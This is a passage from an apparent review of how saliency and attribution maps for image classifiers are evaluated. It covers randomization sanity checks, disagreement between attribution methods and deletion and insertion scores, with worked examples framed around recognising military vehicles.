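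The repair depends on having many labels. By their estimate, it keeps one pixel in a thousand of a random network's map with ImageNet's 1,000 labels, one in ten with the ten vehicle types of MSTAR, and half with only "tank" and "truck". The actual shares can be up to twice as high, because the rule keeps both the highest positive and the lowest negative value. With two labels, the object's outline would remain visible.

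### When a random network may rightly highlight the object

Adebayo and colleagues read an unchanged map as a fault of the attribution method. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the images may be the cause instead. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so even a random network can respond to nothing else. Faithful maps of the random and trained networks would both highlight the digit, and so would agree without the method being at fault. Yona and Greenfeld suspect a similar effect in ImageNet, where photographs tend to show one object in the centre.

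They put this in the language of causal inference. The task on which researchers trained a network determines the network's weights, and it also determines which images they test. It therefore confounds the comparison between a trained and an untrained network. To remove the confounding, one has to average over tasks:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\,\Pr(T = t \mid X = x).$$

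Here $S(x; M_t)$ is the map of image $x$ for a network trained on task $t$, $M'$ is the random network, and the last factor is the probability that an image like $x$ belongs to task $t$. The original test uses only the natural task, such as naming the digit. Yona and Greenfeld added tasks for which a trained network should rely on something other than what a random network responds to.

In one experiment, researchers deleted the bottom half of a random half of the MNIST images and trained a network to say whether an image was complete. On complete digits, this network's Guided Backpropagation maps differed clearly from those of a network with random weights. In another experiment, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to name the digit and another to name the added shape. Each reached 99% accuracy. For each network, Guided Backpropagation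 and the plain gradient both highlighted whichever it had learned to name, the digit or the shape. The maps of a network with random weights looked different from those of both trained networks.

For photographs, they pasted two small ImageNet pictures side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon. One picture came from a group of five categories that included espresso, and its label was always the label of the pair. The other came from a group that included baboon. They fine-tuned a network on this task, and it reached about 77% accuracy. With both attribution methods, its map highlighted only the espresso. A random network and a network trained only on ordinary ImageNet produced maps that covered both the espresso and the baboon.

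These results show that Guided Backpropagation depends at least partly on the weights, but they are mostly example maps, with no measure of how often the maps were right. They also seem to conflict with Selvaraju and colleagues' finding that the method gives nearly the same map for "cat" and "dog" in a photograph of both animals. The results could both be explained if Guided Backpropagation shows which parts of the image the network's features respond to, but little about why the network chose one label over another. The network that learned to ignore baboons may have stopped computing features for them, so the ReLUs for those features stay closed and the map leaves baboons out. A network trained to recognise cats and dogs computes features for both, so the method has little to distinguish one label from the other.

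Averaging over tasks also matters less to someone who uses a classifier than to someone who judges a method. The sum can be large because of a half-digit task that nobody will ever run, while the term for the natural task stays close to zero. An operator's classifier has one task. If the maps of the trained and the random network agree on that task, the operator can learn nothing about the training from the map, whichever explanation of the agreement is right.

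Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the sanity checks are too weak to choose between methods, because the gradient and Guided Backpropagation both pass the modified version. They accept the principle behind the checks, writing that nobody should use a method that is independent of the model to explain or debug it.

### Noise, skip connections and the occlusion gap

Binder and colleagues attack the test from the other side and argue that a large change in the map can be a bad sign. For a patch $A$ of one map and the same patch $B$ of the other, SSIM multiplies two factors. One compares the averages of the patches. The other is

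$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)+c}{\mathrm{Var}(A)+\mathrm{Var}(B)+c},$$

where Cov is the covariance, which is high if the two patches are bright and dark in the same places, Var is the variance and $c$ is a small constant. If a method outputs pure noise, the covariance is zero, and the whole product falls to almost nothing. A random number generator would thus get a nearly perfect result in the randomization test. Running the generator twice on the same trained network would expose it. That control does not help with the gradient, which comes out the same every time but which in deep ReLU networks has statistics much like those of noise. Some of the gradient's good result in the test may be due to its graininess.

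Their second argument is that the cascading test leaves the trained weights of the lower layers in place until late. Write the network as $g(\phi(x))$, with $\phi$ the layers that are still trained and $g$ the randomized layers above them. If $\phi$ does not respond to a stretch of lake or grass, the output cannot respond to it either, whatever $g$ is, so a faithful map must leave it blank both before and after $g$ is randomized. Binder and colleagues kept the lower layers of VGG-16 and randomized the rest. In their maps, the lake surface, the grass and the skin stayed unimportant, and the outline of a fish and a golfer's flagstick stayed visible.

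Skip connections add to this. Many networks, such as the ResNet family, add a layer's output back in a few layers later, so part of the signal bypasses the weights in between. When Binder and colleagues randomized one of the last convolutional layers in a 34-layer ResNet, its scores for the 1,000 labels still correlated strongly with the original scores. The map also hardly changed, which is appropriate because the network was behaving much as before.

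Third, suppose that one group of units in any ReLU network has outputs at least $K$ times larger than another group's, and that random weights combine the two. Binder and colleagues prove that the probability of the small outputs contributing more than the large ones is the upper tail, beyond $K$, of a Cauchy distribution whose width depends on the group sizes. For groups of equal size and $K = 10$, this probability is at most about 3%. Regions that strongly excite the lower layers therefore tend to dominate the output however the layers above are randomized, so a map that reflects this correctly will still point to them.

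This weakens any ranking of methods by how much their maps change. It is less of a defence for Guided Backpropagation, whose maps also survived the last stage of the cascade, when no trained layer remained and the argument from $\phi$ no longer applied. Only the argument from large activations still applies there, and it leads to the same conclusion as the point about centred objects, that a random network may depend on the object too.

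Binder and colleagues had begun with a discrepancy between two tests. On the first 1,000 validation images of ImageNet, they replaced the 30 highest-ranked patches with blurred copies and recorded how far the network's output fell, to measure whether the highlighted pixels matter to the classifier. Guided Backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients on this test, but all three beat it in the randomization test. *Hidden Monotonicity* (Zimmermann and Loho, 2026) reports a similar result for VGG-16. On selectivity, which tracks the fall in the output as the top-ranked regions are removed and for which lower is better, Guided Backpropagation scored 3.28 and Integrated Gradients 4.84. The comparison somewhat favours Guided Backpropagation, because Zimmermann and Loho picked the layer at which it did best and gave Integrated Gradients no such choice.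 A random map scored 3.57, also better than Integrated Gradients, so the measure is itself somewhat suspect.

Binder and colleagues take the gap as evidence against the randomization test, since occlusion examines the trained network that people will use. Their experiment cannot exclude another explanation. Most networks trained on ImageNet rely on the object to some extent, so a method that redraws the object will put its highest values on pixels that matter. It would still highlight the object if the network had learned to look at the background. The occlusion score would then reflect a fact about ImageNet classifiers in general, and the user would learn nothing from it about the classifier at hand. Testing both methods on a network known to rely on the background would distinguish the two explanations.

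All three groups agree that a map which ignores the model cannot explain it, but they disagree about how to identify such a map. Binder and colleagues write that their results do not contradict the claim that changing a model's parameters should change its explanation. They would use the test as a yes-or-no check for any effect of randomization, not to rank the methods that pass. Adebayo and colleagues had described their own work as a step towards more rigorous evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods".

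### Detectors and transformers

Operators encounter detectors more often than classifiers, and detectors behave differently in the test. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) tested Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients, each with and without SmoothGrad, on three detectors trained on photographs of everyday scenes. They computed maps for the label and for each coordinate of the bounding box, and rated by eye how sensitive each map was to random weights. They added points if, for example, the map's texture changed, and subtracted points if the random network's map looked like an edge drawing or highlighted only the detected object, so a higher total means a more sensitive map.

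| Detector | Guided Backpropagation | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

Adding SmoothGrad changed none of these totals. Guided Backpropagation gets a 7 on EfficientDet-D0 because that detector contains no ReLUs, so the method's special rule never applies and it reduces to the ordinary gradient. On Faster R-CNN, the maps contained a checkerboard pattern that remained after randomization and kept the SSIM high. Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that sensitivity depends more on the detector than on the method. Their evidence is thin, since the ratings rest on 15 images and subjective criteria, and their verdicts conflict. They write in the discussion of results that all the methods pass the weight test for detectors, but in the conclusion that only EfficientDet-D0 gives explanations that pass both tests.

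The label test used sonar images of underwater debris, which are closer to radar images than photographs are. It compared an SSD detector trained on the correct data with one trained on random labels and distorted boxes. All the maps differed between the two detectors, but for some objects only in intensity and texture. Most displays rescale each map to run from 0 to 1, which removes the difference in intensity, so for those objects the operator could notice only a change in texture.

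Vision transformers, a newer type of network, cut an image into patches and combine information across all of them using computed attention weights. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) includes randomization tests of a common transformer, ViT-B/16. The paper mainly studies layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a family of methods that pass the score backward layer by layer, with each unit dividing its share among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. After full randomization, the map from one standard LRP rule still had a rank correlation of 0.454 with the trained network's map, ignoring sign, the highest of all the methods tested. On VGG-16, the correlation for another LRP rule was 0.341. In their calibration, Adebayo and colleagues found values near zero for unrelated maps, so a good part of these maps does not come from training.

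The paper also measured how much the calculation inside the network had changed. It treats LRP as a distribution over paths from the output back to the pixels and computes the distance, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the distributions for the trained and the randomized network. This distance jumped as soon as the first layer was randomized and stayed close to the level for fully random networks. Across images, it was nearly unrelated to how similar the maps looked, with an absolute correlation of at most 0.19. So the network's calculation can change almost completely while the map keeps much of its structure. This result strengthens the case of Adebayo and colleagues against judging maps by eye. It also shows that the paths contain information about the weights, which is lost when the method adds the paths up into one number per pixel.

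The choice of measure matters again in *qZACH-ViT* (Angelakis, 2026), which tested a small transformer for medical images, with about 250,000 weights, on four images from each of seven collections. One measure was cosine similarity, which is 1 when two maps are identical up to scale. After full randomization of the weights, Integrated Gradients changed most, with a cosine of 0.628 between its new and original maps. RISE and a method that follows the attention weights through the layers stayed close to 1. The transformer also has a built-in map, which records the evidence that each patch adds to the score, and this kept a cosine of 0.963. But the ranking of its patches had a slight negative correlation with the original ranking, and only 10.9% of the patches in its top tenth were the same as before, compared with the 10% expected by chance.

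Both numbers are correct, because the values in such maps are all positive and close together, which keeps the cosine high even when the ranking changes. The RISE map of the two-pixel classifier had values of 4 and 3.5. If randomization swapped them, the cosine would be 0.99, yet after rescaling, the red would move from one pixel to the other. For someone who looks at highlights, the overlap of the top-ranked regions is more relevant, and by that measure the built-in map passes. Angelakis notes that the attention method with near-perfect cosine was also the strongest on occlusion-type scores, and treats those scores with caution for that reason. The gap that Binder and colleagues found between the two kinds of test thus appears in transformers too, though the sample was only 28 images.

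### A centred picture of a vehicle

The experiments above used everyday photographs, digits, clothing, medical images and sonar, so applying their results to vehicles requires inference. The inference is fairly direct for a picture cropped around a single vehicle, such as the images in MSTAR or the small cut-outs that a system might show beside a detection, because these pictures combine all the conditions that made the maps from trained and random networks look alike.

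A cropped picture contains one object, in the middle, so by Yona and Greenfeld's argument even a faithful map of a random network might highlight the vehicle. The vehicle has sharper edges than grass or sand, and Guided Backpropagation would trace them whether or not the network was trained. In a radar image, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients with a black baseline both multiply gradients by the strength of the echo, so the vehicle would stand out against the clutter for almost any weights. Its strong echoes are also likely to excite the lower layers more than the clutter does, and the result on large activations implies that the vehicle would then dominate the map even when the layers above are random. Once the map has been converted to absolute values, rescaled and smoothed, as is usual for display, a person could see little difference between a trained network's map and an untrained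 one's.

An operator cannot notice when a map does not depend on the trained weights, because the test compares two maps and the operator sees only one. A developer can run the test before anyone relies on the display, using the attribution method, network and kind of image that the system will use. The results on detectors suggest that a method that passes on one architecture may fail on another. The comparison should use the maps as the operator will see them, including any rescaling or removal of signs, and measure how much the highlighted regions overlap. Adding the label test would mean training a copy of the network on vehicle images with shuffled labels. This takes longer but comes closer to the operator's concern, which is whether the highlighted regions would look any different if the network had never learned what distinguishes a T-72 from other vehicles.

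Comparing the maps of a trained and a random network is far more informative when the picture contains more than one vehicle. Following Yona and Greenfeld, a developer could place a tank beside a truck, train the network to name only the tank, and check whether the trained network's map leaves the truck dark while the random network's map covers both. For the same reason, a highlight in a wide frame with several vehicles can be more informative than a highlight in a crop. If the map for one detection falls on one vehicle and not on its neighbour, edges and brightness alone are less likely to explain it, provided the method does not simply limit the map to the detector's box. A developer could also display the map of an untrained copy next to the real one, or subtract it so that the operator sees only what training added.

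A method can pass the randomization test and still highlight the wrong pixels. Reversing the values of a gradient map would give the highest value to the least important pixel and the lowest to the most important. The reversed map would depend on the weights exactly as much as the original and do just as well in the test, but it would point the operator to the wrong part of the image every time. The gradient and Grad-CAM both pass the tests of Adebayo and colleagues, yet they often highlight different things in the same image.

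## Why attribution methods disagree

Two attribution methods can both depend on the trained weights and still give different maps for the same output. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) measured how much six common methods disagree and asked data scientists how they decide which explanation to believe.

### Measures of agreement

Krishna and colleagues first interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results disagreed. The data scientists considered results to disagree when the most important features differed, came in a different order, or had opposite signs. They did not compare the attribution values themselves, because 24 of the 25 thought values from different methods were not comparable.

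The researchers turned these answers into six measures. Suppose that two maps for the label "T-72" give the following values to four patches of an image:

| Patch | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|
| Track marks | −0.5 | 0.4 |
| Turret | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Hull | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Shadow | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Four of the measures look only at the top $k$ features, ranked by size without regard to sign. With $k = 3$, the two maps score as follows:

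| Measure | Definition | A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | share of the top three that both maps have in common | 1 |
| Sign agreement | the same, counting only features with the same sign | 0.67 |
| Rank agreement | the same, counting only features in the same position | 0.33 |
| Signed rank agreement | the same, counting only features that match in both | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman correlation over all four patches | 0.8 |
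| Pairwise rank agreement | share of all pairs of patches that both maps put in the same order | 0.83 |

The same two maps can thus score anywhere from 0 to 1. A display that shows the top three patches without their signs would make A and B look alike, although the track marks count against the label in A and for it in B.

### Six methods on four data sets

Krishna and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a neural network and two kinds of tree-based model on two tables, one of 4,937 criminal defendants with seven features each and the other of 1,000 loan applicants with twenty. They also trained a network to sort news sentences by topic, and used a pretrained ResNet-18 on 1,449 photographs. The attribution methods were the gradient, SmoothGrad, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, LIME and KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by fitting a linear model to masked copies of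 the input. The researchers raised the number of samples until the explanations hardly changed, so sampling noise explains little of the disagreement they found.

For the defendants, the gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed closely with Integrated Gradients. Methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. Ten of the 15 pairings of the six methods had a negative rank correlation for some defendants. Disagreement was worse on text, where rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairings.

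The photographs gave both the best and the worst agreement. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90 and a feature agreement of 0.95. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001, about what two unrelated maps would give. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the size of the scored units affects agreement. It probably also helped that LIME and KernelSHAP both fit a linear model to masked copies, and that the patches were outlines drawn by people, usually only a few per photograph. Sarpong and Commey say the study found a median rank correlation below 0.5, but Krishna and colleagues state no such overall figure, and it would hide this spread.

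In a separate study, 25 researchers and engineers each saw five pairs of explanations for the defendants' data. They judged that the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed in 68% of cases, even though, according to the paper's appendix, the study used the defendant on whom each pair of methods' rankings correlated best. When participants had to choose, without being able to test the explanations against the network, they picked KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that included it and gradient times input in 7%. A third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another third were that one explanation fitted their intuition better, which is a judgment of plausibility.

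Krishna and colleagues also report that 12 of the 14 people who had met such disagreements in their own work (86%) relied on arbitrary heuristics or had no way to resolve them. Seven had a personal rule, such as a favourite method, and five had no answer. The other two proposed measuring fidelity to the model.

### Recent measurements on image classifiers

*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) compared Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP, a family of Shapley-value estimators, on two networks that read chest X-rays. Grad-CAM passed the randomization test on both. The paper reduced each map to one number, how concentrated its attribution was on the chest, and correlated these numbers between methods. For the convolutional network, Grad-CAM and SHAP correlated at 0.66 to 0.79, but LIME correlated with either at only 0.06 to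 0.45. For the vision transformer, LIME and SHAP correlated at 0.51 to 0.62, but Grad-CAM correlated with either at only 0.08 to 0.22. Two maps that highlight opposite lungs can have the same concentration on the chest, so these figures may well overstate how similar the maps looked.

The best method also changes with the network. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) ran the pointing game on eight networks, where a randomly placed point scored 0.61. Grad-CAM++ scored 0.97 on a convolutional network and 0.49 on the transformer ViT-B/16. Plain Grad-CAM fell from 0.98 to 0.55 on a transformer with a simplified form of attention. These scores measure plausibility, but they are still a reason not to choose a method because it did well on another network. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) cites a similar result for chest X-rays, where the repeatability of XRAI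 maps differed between two convolutional networks.

Measured disagreement also depends on the chosen threshold. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of malaria classifiers, marks the pixels where two maps differ by more than a threshold. Raising the threshold shrinks the marked area to the pixels that differ most.

The same method can also produce different maps for different classifiers, and this may reflect a real difference in what the classifiers use. In *Trusting Right Predictions for Wrong Reasons* (2026), three networks for diagnosing lung cancer gave almost identical predictions, with correlations of at least 0.99, but their LIME maps correlated at only 0.22 to 0.25. Some of that gap may be noise, since LIME samples its masks at random. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) provides a better-controlled comparison, in which Grad-CAM maps agreed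 much less between network architectures than within one.

### A classifier with two cues

A classifier small enough to calculate by hand shows how methods can disagree when none of them has made an error. Let its score for "T-72" be

$$f = \min(1,\ v+b),$$

where $v$ is a cue from the vehicle and $b$ a cue from the background, such as track marks. Each is 1 if present and 0 if absent. Both are present in the image, so the score is 1, and either alone would have been enough.

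The gradient measures how much the score changes when a cue changes slightly. The sum $v+b$ is 2, well above the limit of 1, so slightly weakening either cue leaves the score at 1, and the gradient is 0 for both.

Occlusion measures how far the score falls when one cue is removed and the other stays. Without the vehicle the score is $\min(1, 0+1) = 1$, and without the background it is also 1, so occlusion again gives both cues 0.

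Integrated Gradients divides the rise in score from 0 with neither cue to 1 with both. On the straight line between the two images, both cues have strength $t$ and the score is $\min(1, 2t)$. The slope for each cue is 1 until $t = ½$ and 0 afterwards, so each gets 0.5. Shapley values average over the two orders of adding the cues. The first cue added raises the score by 1 and the second adds nothing, so each again gets 0.5.

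One could also measure how far the score rises when only one cue is present, which is 1 for the vehicle and 1 for the background. The vehicle's importance is therefore 0, 0.5 or 1 depending on the question, and each value is correct for its question.

Two more classifiers, one that averages the cues and one that requires both, show how much each number leaves out. The table gives the attribution for the vehicle, which equals that for the background in every case.

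| Classifier | Gradient | Occlusion | Integrated Gradients, Shapley | Vehicle alone | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either cue is enough: $\min(1, v+b)$ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | −1 |
| Average: $(v+b)/2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both needed: $\max(0, v+b-1)$ | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values give the same map for all three classifiers. Yet if the vehicle drove away and left its tracks, the first classifier would still return 1, the second 0.5 and the third 0. Gradient and occlusion maps differ across the three, but for the first they are empty, as they would be for a classifier that returns 1 for every image.

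The last column is the interaction between the cues, $f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0)$. It is negative when either cue can replace the other and positive when both are needed. A heat map has only one number per pixel, so it cannot show the interaction as a separate value.

Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, study this problem with networks trained on logical rules, where researchers know which inputs are enough for the right answer. They distinguish the smallest set of inputs that determines the label from the set of all inputs that carry relevant information. In the first classifier, the vehicle and the background are each a smallest set, and the full set contains both. They expect a map to mark at least one of two redundant inputs, but the gradient and occlusion mark neither in this classifier. Every method they analysed missed needed information in some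 scenario, and many gave non-zero scores to inputs that were irrelevant by construction. They also argue for interaction scores, because a single score per input loses the relation between inputs.

### Defect or expected result

Krishna and colleagues treat disagreement as a defect that leaves practitioners with no principled way to choose an explanation, so they may act on a misleading one. They call for measures that would identify the reliable explanation. Sarpong and Commey think most disagreement should be expected, because the methods compute different quantities. Each method fixes what it means for a feature to be absent, which reference image to compare with, which path to follow and which altered copies to try. In their view, users can learn about the model from a disagreement between two methods only to the extent that the methods share these choices.

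They propose checking four things before anyone reports that two methods disagree:

1. Both methods explain the same output, such as the score for one label, and use the same units, such as pixels or patches.
2. They treat absent features alike and use the same baseline.
3. Neither result is far from what the same method gives with many more samples or steps.
4. Only if the first three hold does the difference count as a substantive disagreement.

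The results of Krishna and colleagues fit this reading well. They found agreement between gradient and SmoothGrad, which both measure sensitivity, and between gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, which both measure contribution. The correlation of 0.001 on photographs is between a sensitivity method and a contribution method.

The principle is too strong if taken strictly, though. In the two-cue example, occlusion and Shapley values use the same output, units and reference, and differ only in the combinations of cues they use. They agree on the averaging classifier and disagree on the other two. Their disagreement therefore shows something about the classifier, namely that the effect of one cue depends on the other. If a vehicle's occlusion score is much lower than its Shapley value, a developer has reason to suspect that something else in the picture can stand in for it.

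Methods can also disagree because one of them gives a poor answer. Guided Backpropagation satisfies at most one of the nine mathematical properties that Sarpong and Commey compare, and that one only conditionally. It is hard to say what question its maps answer. The survey also cites a theorem that no method can have all of a short list of desirable properties, so there is no point in waiting for a single best method. A user can still decide which question matters and choose a method that answers it, but the participants in the 2022 study mostly chose by reputation, habit or intuition.

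### Training a classifier so that its maps agree

Another response is to change the classifier. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, add a term to the training objective that rewards agreement between two attribution methods $E_1$ and $E_2$:

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,\ell_{\text{task}} - \lambda\big[\mu\, s(E_1,E_2) + (1-\mu)\,p(E_1,E_2)\big].$$

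Here $\ell_{\text{task}}$ is the usual penalty for wrong labels, $s$ is the Spearman correlation of the ranks, and $p$ is the Pearson correlation of the values. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much agreement counts relative to accuracy. The paper prints a plus sign before $\lambda$, but training lowers $L$, so rewarding agreement requires a minus. The experiments used the gradient and Integrated Gradients as the two methods, with small networks trained on three tabular datasets of six or seven features each.

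On housing data, the pairwise rank agreement between the two methods rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, which the training had not targeted, rose from 56% to 79%. On electricity data, agreement improved with a loss of less than two percentage points of accuracy. The networks also became more nearly linear, which makes sense because a gradient that is the same everywhere equals its average along a path. Linearity does not fully explain the improvement, since another way of making the networks more linear hardly increased agreement.

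Schwarzschild and colleagues checked that the explanations had not become uninformative by adding random columns to the data and counting how often at least one appeared among the top five features. For LIME on the electricity data, the rate was 11.8% without the new term and 9.1% with it, compared with over 98% by chance. The check rules out explanations that are pure noise, but it can't show whether the maps rank the real features correctly, and the researchers acknowledge that they have no true attributions to compare with.

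Agreement between methods is not evidence that they are faithful. If a classifier is $f = b$, which does not use the vehicle at all, every contribution method gives 0 for the vehicle and 1 for the background. Methods can also agree because they share a flaw. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients with a black baseline, for example, both give almost no weight to a radar shadow, even if the classifier relies on it. In the two-cue example, the methods disagree although each correctly answers a different question. Training for agreement may help if it produces a simpler classifier, for which the different questions have the same answer. But the maps then describe the retrained classifier, and its remaining dependence on the background would need a separate test. The experiments on small tables are also weak evidence about images with thousands of pixels.

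### One map on the operator's screen

The data scientists knew that their explanations disagreed, but an operator who sees only one map does not, because somebody chose the method long before the detection appeared. Digital Shield, a system for aerial images that computes approximate Shapley values, would highlight the vehicle and the track marks equally for all three classifiers in the table. If it used occlusion instead, the map would be blank for the classifier that needs only one cue. An operator told to dismiss alerts that highlight irrelevant ground might therefore dismiss that classifier's detection with Shapley values but not with occlusion, although the image, the classifier and the score were the same.

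The second step of the operator's reasoning, "the classifier used the vehicle", can mean that the vehicle contributed to the score, that it was necessary for the score, or that it was sufficient by itself. For $\min(1, v+b)$, the first and third are true and the second is false.

Showing several maps would reveal the disagreement, but the operator might then prefer the map that fits intuition, as a third of the explanations in the 2022 study describe. Counting how many methods agree looks more objective. In *Explainable Deep Learning for Malaria Parasite Detection and Species Differentiation*, Bitew, Almaw and colleagues (2026) tested such a count on 2,847 cut-outs from blood smears. Species labels supported by at least two of Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP were right in 86.2% of cases, compared with 78.9% for the rest.

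A method "supported" a label if the top quarter of its map overlapped the annotator's box around the parasite with an IoU of at least 0.5. Two maps that highlighted the same stain beside the parasite would agree completely, but neither would support the label. Since the highlight always covers a quarter of the cut-out, it can reach that IoU only if the box covers between an eighth and a half of the cut-out, so the number of supporting methods depends partly on the parasite's size. An operator has no annotated box, and the detector's own box can't replace it because the detector also draws boxes around false alarms.

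A developer can reduce the problem by deciding what the explanation should answer before choosing a method. It would help an operator to know whether the classifier would have given the same label without the vehicle. Integrated Gradients can test this for the two-cue classifier if the reference is the same ground without the vehicle, instead of an empty image. The score then stays at 1 along the whole path, so the vehicle's attribution drops from 0.5 to 0. A simpler test is to replace the vehicle with ground, run the classifier again and display both scores, which are both 1 in this case. On a real image, the second score would depend on what the developer painted over the vehicle.

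## Deletion and insertion scores

A developer can test whether a classifier relies on a vehicle in an image by covering the vehicle and running the classifier again. Deletion and insertion scores extend this test to a whole saliency map. The evaluator removes or restores pixels in the order the map ranks them and records how the classifier's score changes. Unlike localisation scores, deletion and insertion scores don't depend on an outline drawn by a person, so a map that highlights the road does well if the classifier recognises cars by the road. Many researchers therefore use them as their main measure of faithfulness.

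### How an evaluator computes them

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, ask what makes one map better than another, using a handwritten 3 as an example. A map that marks the whole digit looks sensible but does not explain the label, because an 8 or a 9 has most of the same strokes. A useful map marks the horizontal bar in the middle and the gap on the left.

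Researchers had already tested maps on black-and-white images by pixel flipping, which switches the highest-ranked pixels to the opposite value. A colour pixel has no opposite, so Samek and colleagues generalised the procedure to regions of a photograph, which the evaluator overwrites with a fill value:

1. Run the classifier on the image and record the score for its label.
2. Sort the regions by their value in the map, highest first.
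3. Overwrite the highest-ranked region, run the classifier again and record the score.
4. Continue down the ranking.

The test uses only the order of the values, so multiplying the whole map by ten changes nothing. One way to summarise the recorded scores is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), the average fall over $L$ steps:

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\big(f(x) - f(x^{(j)})\big),$$

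where $x^{(j)}$ is the image after $j$ removals. The evaluator then averages over many images. *Deep interpretable architecture for plant diseases classification* (2019) uses 11 steps and reports an AOPC of 0.907 for its own method, which means that the classifier lost the label almost at once. On three collections of photographs, Samek and colleagues found that layer-wise relevance propagation did better than the gradient and an older backward-pass method called deconvolution.

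Petsiuk and colleagues turned the procedure into the two scores that most papers now report. For the deletion score, the evaluator removes pixels, highest-ranked first, and measures the area under the curve of the classifier's probability. A good map makes the probability drop quickly, so a smaller area is better. For the insertion score, the evaluator starts with an empty or blurred image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, and a larger area is better.

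Suppose a classifier labels an image "T-72" with probability 0.96, and the evaluator removes a quarter of the image at a time, in the order given by each of two saliency maps.

| Share of the image removed | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 25% | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 75% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 100% | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Deletion score | 0.30 | 0.575 |

To get the area, the evaluator averages the probabilities at the two ends of each step, adds up the averages and multiplies by the width of a step. For map A this is 0.25 × (0.68 + 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.07) = 0.30, and for map B 0.25 × (0.93 + 0.80 + 0.45 + 0.12) = 0.575. Map A ranks better on this score and on the AOPC, which is 0.775 for A and 0.50 for B. Both columns end at 0.04 because removing every pixel produces the same image in any order.

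The score depends on how many pixels the evaluator removes or inserts. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) notes that most studies go through the whole image, but some stop after 3.6%, 30% or 50% of the pixels. A map C with the probabilities 0.96, 0.35, 0.30, 0.28 and 0.04 would have a better deletion score than map A if the evaluator stopped after the first quarter (0.655 against 0.68), but a worse one over the whole image (0.36 against 0.30). Steps of 25% are also too coarse for small targets. If a vehicle covers 4% of the image, the first step may remove the whole vehicle and about five times as much ground. The evaluator needs steps of 1% or less to see which part of the vehicle the map ranked highest.

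For a detector, which outputs boxes as well as labels, *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) replaces the probability with a similarity between the original detection and the detector's output on the altered image. If the similarity depends on the box, it can fall because the box has shifted, even if the detector still labels the object a tank.

### Necessary pixels and sufficient pixels

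Deletion tests whether the classifier needs the highest-ranked pixels, and insertion tests whether those pixels are enough. For the two-cue classifier $\min(1, v+b)$, either the vehicle or the background is enough, so removing one cue leaves the score at 1 and removing both brings it to 0. The deletion and insertion scores are both 0.75, whichever cue the map ranks first. For the classifier that needs both cues, the score falls to 0 after the first removal, and the deletion and insertion scores are both 0.25. The same map thus gets a poor deletion score on the first classifier and a good one on the second, although it is equally correct for both. Deletion scores can compare maps of one classifier, but they don't show which of two classifiers has the more trustworthy maps.

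On real networks, the two scores often rank attribution methods differently. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, computed both scores for ResNet50, a 50-layer convolutional network, on 3,000 ImageNet photographs, using black as the fill value. The table gives the scores for five of the eleven existing methods they compared.

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
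|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.563 | 0.139 |
| RISE | 0.480 | 0.125 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.395 | 0.117 |
| Gradient | 0.257 | 0.125 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.154 | 0.065 |

Integrated Gradients has the best deletion score of the eleven methods and the worst insertion score. A reader who saw only one of these scores would form a confident impression of the method, which would be favorable or unfavorable depending on the score.

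Part of the reason is the shape of the maps. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) varied the coarseness of its maps on 1,000 photographs and found that insertion scores improved as the maps spread out, while deletion scores improved as they sharpened. A broad highlight restores more of the surroundings early on, which helps the network recognise the object. Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, saw the same pattern in networks that label every pixel of a photograph. A method that masks regions did best on deletion, and a method that averages gradients into broad maps did best on insertion. They decided not to rank methods by insertion alone.

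A random ranking is a useful baseline for these scores. In *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021), random maps got higher insertion scores than occlusion in three of four comparisons, and higher than gradient times input in three of four. RISE scored far above random in all four. A published score therefore means little without the score for random maps, just as a localisation score means little without a chance level.

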